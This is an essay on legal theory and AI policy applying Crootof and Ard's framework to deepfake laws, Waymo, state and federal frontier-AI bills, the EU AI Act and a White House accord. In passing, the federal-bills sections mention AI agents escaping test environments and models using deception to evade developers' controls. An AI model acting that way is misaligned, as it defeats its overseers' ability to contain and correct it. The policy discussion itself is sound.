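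The first error can also last a long time. Companies that already have a licence may quietly support a restriction because it keeps competitors out. Perhaps nobody has much to gain from fighting a restriction on software that volunteers give away. The people irradiated food would have saved from infection can't campaign, because nobody knows who they are. Crootof and Ard acknowledge that correction depends on how concentrated and powerful the affected groups are, so the table describes a tendency.

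### Deepfakes of politicians and of private people

Crootof and Ard cite a December 2019 US law on foreign political deepfakes as evidence that powerful people get quicker protection. They say Congress passed this "self-protective" law roughly a year after deepfakes came to public attention. The gap may be closer to two years, since the word "deepfake" dates from late 2017.

The law is also very modest. It bans nothing, but requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign deepfakes and to notify Congress's intelligence committees when a foreign actor aims one at American elections or politics. Congress removed a requirement for annual updates in 2022, according to the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*. The law was also part of a $738 billion defence bill. According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation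 on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), the Senate passed that bill by 86 votes to 8. The deepfake law's quick passage is therefore weaker evidence of political self-interest than it first appears.

Private victims waited until May 2025 for the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. It criminalises publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Its much greater strength may partly explain why it took longer. Virginia had extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019, before Congress protected itself. But the delay in Congress still supports Crootof and Ard's argument. Several large platforms backed the bill, so organised opposition from industry can't explain the delay. The victims, many of them teenage girls, had to find influential supporters, who eventually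 included Melania Trump.

The EU acted faster once there was a scandal. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban "nudification" systems, after worldwide outrage that year over images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The ban covers AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Developers must therefore take precautions before release, although lawmakers imposed this duty only after many people had been harmed.

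The same agreement postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. This is roughly what public-choice theory would predict, since a scandal with visible victims had led to a ban, while the more diffuse group of people who would benefit from those duties had to wait.

The same problem arises in enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible on 2 December, the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too soon to judge any law, and the fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover. But anonymous operators are hard to fine, and somebody has to keep pressing regulators to find them.

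### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI companies did badly in the US elections of November 2026, which is not what we would expect if concentrated industries usually out-organise the public. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described how industry-backed super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns, set out to block state AI rules and punish legislators who proposed them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the AI and cryptocurrency groups won races that were already safe, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future, the main AI industry network, lost all three competitive races it entered.

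This is weaker evidence against Crootof and Ard than it looks, because the money did not divide neatly between industry and the public. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million spent by super PACs opposed to stricter rules and $44.4 million by groups that favoured them. The AI company Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit behind one of the networks favouring stricter rules. Other money came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The industry's opponents were therefore organised interests, including part of the industry itself, rather than a scattered public that had overcome the difficulty of organising.

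The Democratic landslide also makes the effect of the spending hard to measure. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Both could be true if most of these voters would have chosen the same party anyway.

The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres, which is clearer evidence of public opposition. But a data centre's neighbours are few, know who they are and have a lot at stake, so public-choice theory would predict that they organise. A better test will be whether Congress passes a law against the industry's wishes. Hashim thinks the election made strong legislation much more likely, partly because members of Congress will be less afraid of industry money, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

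### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars show how both errors can injure people. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

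Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban will cause injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so past miles may be weak evidence of how safe the present system is. Those miles may also have been mostly on city streets, because Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026. Even if the cars are safer on average, they could still be dangerous around road workers.

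If the ban is a mistake, Waymo has the money and the motive to get it reversed. It can return once it shows regulators that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state could act within six days because Waymo needs permits to operate, so road workers did not have to organise a campaign or wait for a fatal crash. When a technology's faults appear quickly, a permit that regulators can suspend avoids much of the delay that Crootof and Ard worry about, even if regulators initially allowed the technology onto the road.

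### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have taken positions between the two extremes for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

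New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was more precautionary because it would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Such bargaining over a bill's wording resembles how the lead industry held off regulation more than anything in the midterms does.

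Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster identified it as the first state law to require them in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits make it the most demanding of the three, although they will achieve little if they only check a company against a weak framework it wrote itself.

None of these laws requires a company to prove that a model is safe or get permission before releasing it. They are therefore much more permissive than American drug law or the MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress that would require approval before release. But they do impose duties on developers before anything has gone wrong. They also give outsiders more of the information that companies have, which should make it easier for outsiders to discover and correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous model. This is a sensible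 compromise if the likely harms are reversible. Under Crootof and Ard's test, someone who thinks a frontier model could cause an irreversible catastrophe should want more precaution, since a report 72 hours later would not undo it.

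## Which institutions should act, and with what kind of rule

Someone who wants more precaution than a 72-hour incident report still has to decide which institution should exercise it. Crootof and Ard judge institutions by three tests. *Authority* is the legal power to decide. *Competence* includes technical knowledge and the ability to monitor an industry continually and act in time. They leave *legitimacy* largely undefined, but it roughly means that people have good reason to accept an institution's decisions, perhaps because they elected it or it is independent of the companies it regulates.

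An institution can have the expertise to judge a technology but lack the authority to act. For example, a private firm that tests AI models may know far more about them than any judge, but it can't order a developer to withdraw one.

### The railroad regulator and the tractor

Sometimes no existing body seems suitable. In the 1880s the public, and the railroads themselves, pressed the US Congress to address unfair competition and pricing. Congress lacked the economic expertise to set shipping rates and could not monitor them from day to day. It considered letting people sue over unfair rates, but doubted that generalist courts, deciding one case at a time, would know enough or act quickly enough. So in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Crootof and Ard describe as the first independent federal agency.

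The Interstate Commerce Commission's later history, which Ard and Crootof do not discuss, is less encouraging. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the commission the power to set rates. It got that power only in 1906, after almost two decades in which its expertise grew but it had too little authority. Critics later accused it of protecting railroads and trucking companies from competition, and Congress abolished it in 1995. A new AI agency could also fail by having too little authority or by protecting the companies it regulates from competition.

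In other cases, too many agencies could claim authority. Crootof and Ard borrow an example from law professors Paul Ohm and Blake Reid. A John Deere tractor contains so much software that about ten federal agencies, from the Environmental Protection Agency to the Federal Communications Commission, could arguably regulate it. Each may understand its own part well, but their aims can conflict. If one agency lets farmers change the software to repair their tractors, another may worry that farmers will switch off the emission controls.

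AI raises both problems. A chatbot that gives medical and financial advice resembles the tractor, since existing agencies already oversee those subjects. A frontier model that might help someone attack computer networks is more like the railroads, because Congress has never given any agency the job of deciding whether such a model is safe to release. A new agency could fill that gap, but it would also be one more regulator for the chatbot's maker to deal with.

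The later paper in which Crootof and Ard planned to compare institutions, *Institutional Uncertainties*, does not seem to have appeared under that title. Their 2024 handbook chapter is about the choice of legal response, as its title indicates. Writing on his own, Ard argued in a 2020 manuscript that whether a technology disrupts the law depends on whether existing institutions can handle the uncertainties it raises, and he returned to the subject in an essay, *Making Sense of Legal Disruption* (2022). On the manuscript's view, the same chatbot might cause much less trouble in a country with a strong consumer regulator than in one without. But the framework gives no way to weigh the three tests against each other when, say, a court is more independent than an agency but less expert.

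### Courts, legislatures and agencies

Courts have authority over most disputes, and judge-made law adapts fairly easily to new facts. Courts can also make a company hand over internal documents. But they have to wait for a lawsuit, and the parties can end it before an appeals court has ruled, as they did in *Garcia*. The pastor who relied on ChatGPT's medical advice could sensibly seek compensation in court, but courts are poorly suited to deciding whether a model should go on sale, because American federal courts will not usually hear a claim until somebody has been injured or is about to be.

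Congress has the strongest democratic claim to make the basic choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, but it is badly suited to updating technical details. Agencies can hire specialists and change their rules faster. They have only the powers that a legislature gives them, but they sometimes use those powers extensively. For example, after courts and legislatures failed to deal adequately with online privacy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought many cases against companies, and the results became something like a body of privacy law. Supporters praise the FTC's experience, but a critic could fairly reply that Congress never voted for most of those rules.

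In 2014 Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, in keeping with his view that robotics is exceptional. It would have advised courts, states and other agencies and, at least at first, written no rules. This is a good remedy for the tractor problem, since ten agencies could consult the same engineers, and it raises few doubts about legitimacy because existing bodies would keep making the decisions. But a commission that only advises cannot stop anyone from releasing a dangerous product.

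Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until it had approved them. Congress could give the agency that authority by statute. Its competence to judge general-purpose models is more doubtful, because the FDA judges a drug for a stated use and these models have no single use. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require companies to prove frontier models safe before releasing them, as drug makers do.

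The obvious candidate to check such proof is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal checks, warns that such a requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

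Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers CAISI and an alternative, private auditors called independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the alternative, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would do better. But verifiers who depend on developers for income may compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would have to check their work, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to do without. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run system could be faster and more independent.

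### How wording allocates power

Whichever body a legislature chooses, the wording of the rule affects how much that body gets to decide. Crootof and Ard imagine a rule for a public park that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. The ban on AK-47s is highly *tech-specific*, and its drafter has already decided nearly everything. The ban on hurtful activities is *tech-neutral* and leaves a police officer or judge to decide whether it covers archery.

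Whether a rule is tech-specific or tech-neutral is separate from whether it is precise or vague. A town in New York requires people who use leaf blowers to be courteous, a rule that is tech-specific but vague. A ban on all noise above 50 decibels at night is tech-neutral but precise.

Tech-neutral rules give more power to the people who interpret and apply them, including the regulated companies. Airbnb, for example, invoked Section 230, which Congress passed to protect online speech, against laws that restrict short-term rentals. Tech-neutral wording also allows for invention. Rwanda's drone regulators set a safety standard, such as how quickly a drone must be able to stop, and let companies work out how to meet it.

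Tech-specific rules keep more power with lawmakers, who have to update them. Ohm sees this as an advantage because a law about telephones stops being relevant when people move to the internet, and legislators then have to reconsider the rules. But obsolete rules don't always lapse. Crootof and Ard cite a New York law, still in force in 2019, that requires public passenger elevators to have a seat for the operator. Narrow rules can also escape public attention. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a category for companies such as Uber and gave them fewer duties than taxi firms.

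AI laws often rely on a tech-specific measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Such thresholds are clear, but they become outdated quickly. A threshold becomes underinclusive if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, and overinclusive if computation becomes so cheap that harmless models exceed it. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the number unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California a state department may recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them, so specialists have less power there than in the EU and elected politicians have more.

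### Human control and human oversight

Many governments agree that autonomous weapons should be under "meaningful human control", partly because they can interpret the phrase differently. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof saw value in this imprecision because it helps states reach agreement on a changing technology. But she argued that no interpretation should weaken the protections of existing humanitarian law. For instance, a commander's approval of each strike would not excuse using a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific target.

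No international court routinely reviews armies' weapons, so the governments that use them would mostly interpret the phrase for themselves. A treaty banning a list of weapons would be clearer, but it would leave states free to develop anything not on the list. Crootof and Ard think this freedom is largely why states prefer narrow weapons treaties.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price found that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's failings often just add a person to the process. They called this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It is a trap because people and machines create new problems when they work together. For example, a supervisor who rarely has to intervene may lose the skill and attention needed in an emergency.

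They advise lawmakers to decide what purpose a person overseeing an AI system should serve, and then to regulate the whole system, including that person's training and workload. The person might be there to correct errors, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or just take the blame. If a law requires "human oversight" without specifying its purpose, a company can choose whichever role is cheapest.

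### Judges after *Chevron*

U.S. law on who interprets statutes has changed since 2021. Crootof and Ard cite *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) when they explain that Congress often tells an agency to make or update rules. Under *Chevron*, judges also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. If Congress has given the agency discretion, judges check that the agency stayed within the limits and gave good reasons.

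Congress can delegate decisions to agencies, so Crootof and Ard's basic point still holds. But broad wording now gives more power to judges, who are usually the least expert of the possible interpreters. When the highway safety agency decided in 2016 that software could be a "driver", it was interpreting its own regulations, to which a separate and narrower doctrine of deference applies. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI runs a greater risk that a court will reject its reading. If Congress wants specialists to decide something, it should say so explicitly.

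### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer must do:

| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement |
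|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

The SAFE AI Act contains the kind of explicit delegation that *Loper Bright* makes valuable. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That wording resembles "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate, but here an agency would specify what it meant. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. *Humans in the Loop* suggests that CAISI would have to use this power carefully.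 If the aim is to slow research down, for example, it would not be enough to require a reviewer who could approve hundreds of experiments a day.

The draft also covers more of what can go wrong. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover models that developers use only internally, and AI agents have already escaped from test environments. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Courts would compensate victims, which is what they do best, while CAISI would try to prevent the harm.

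The draft is weakest on competence. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The government might therefore have the authority to stop models well before it had enough specialists to judge which ones to stop.

The bills also raise doubts about legitimacy. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, so a regulator in that department would be democratically accountable but less independent than the one Tutt had in mind. The department also exists partly to promote American business. Companies have also tried to influence the rules directly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. He judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make a dangerous release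 harder to prevent than it is now. A company may well have useful expertise, but that does not make it the right body to decide how strictly the government should regulate it.

### Federal and state authority

An earlier dispute was over whether Congress should override state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This is right about a president acting alone, but agencies can override state law if Congress has given them the power.

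DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have spared state laws of "general applicability" but could have overridden state laws on frontier developers. A state's power would have depended on how it worded its laws. It could have held an AI company liable under ordinary negligence law, but perhaps could not have required the company to publish a safety framework.

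The federal replacement would have been stricter in some respects and weaker in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm in its definition of a "critical safety incident", but it left out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

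The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place protects the public if the federal regulator turns out to be weak, but it means developers, like the tractor maker, have several regulators to satisfy.

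### The European Commission and the White House accord

The European Commission already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce these providers' duties, which avoids some of the tractor problem, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Nobody elects the Commission directly, but the European Parliament and the member states passed the Act, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice. The main uncertainty is whether the Commission has authority over all testing before release, because the research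 exemption may cover some of it.

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what to check.

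Crootof and Ard observe that the flexibility of such "soft law" often compensates for its lack of legal force. It can also start much sooner than an agency that needs 18 months to prepare. But in a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits under standards the government sets. The objection is strong, though public promises can acquire some legal force. If a company announced an audit and never did it, the FTC could treat the announcement as a deceptive practice, much as it did when companies broke their own privacy policies. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be harder to pursue.
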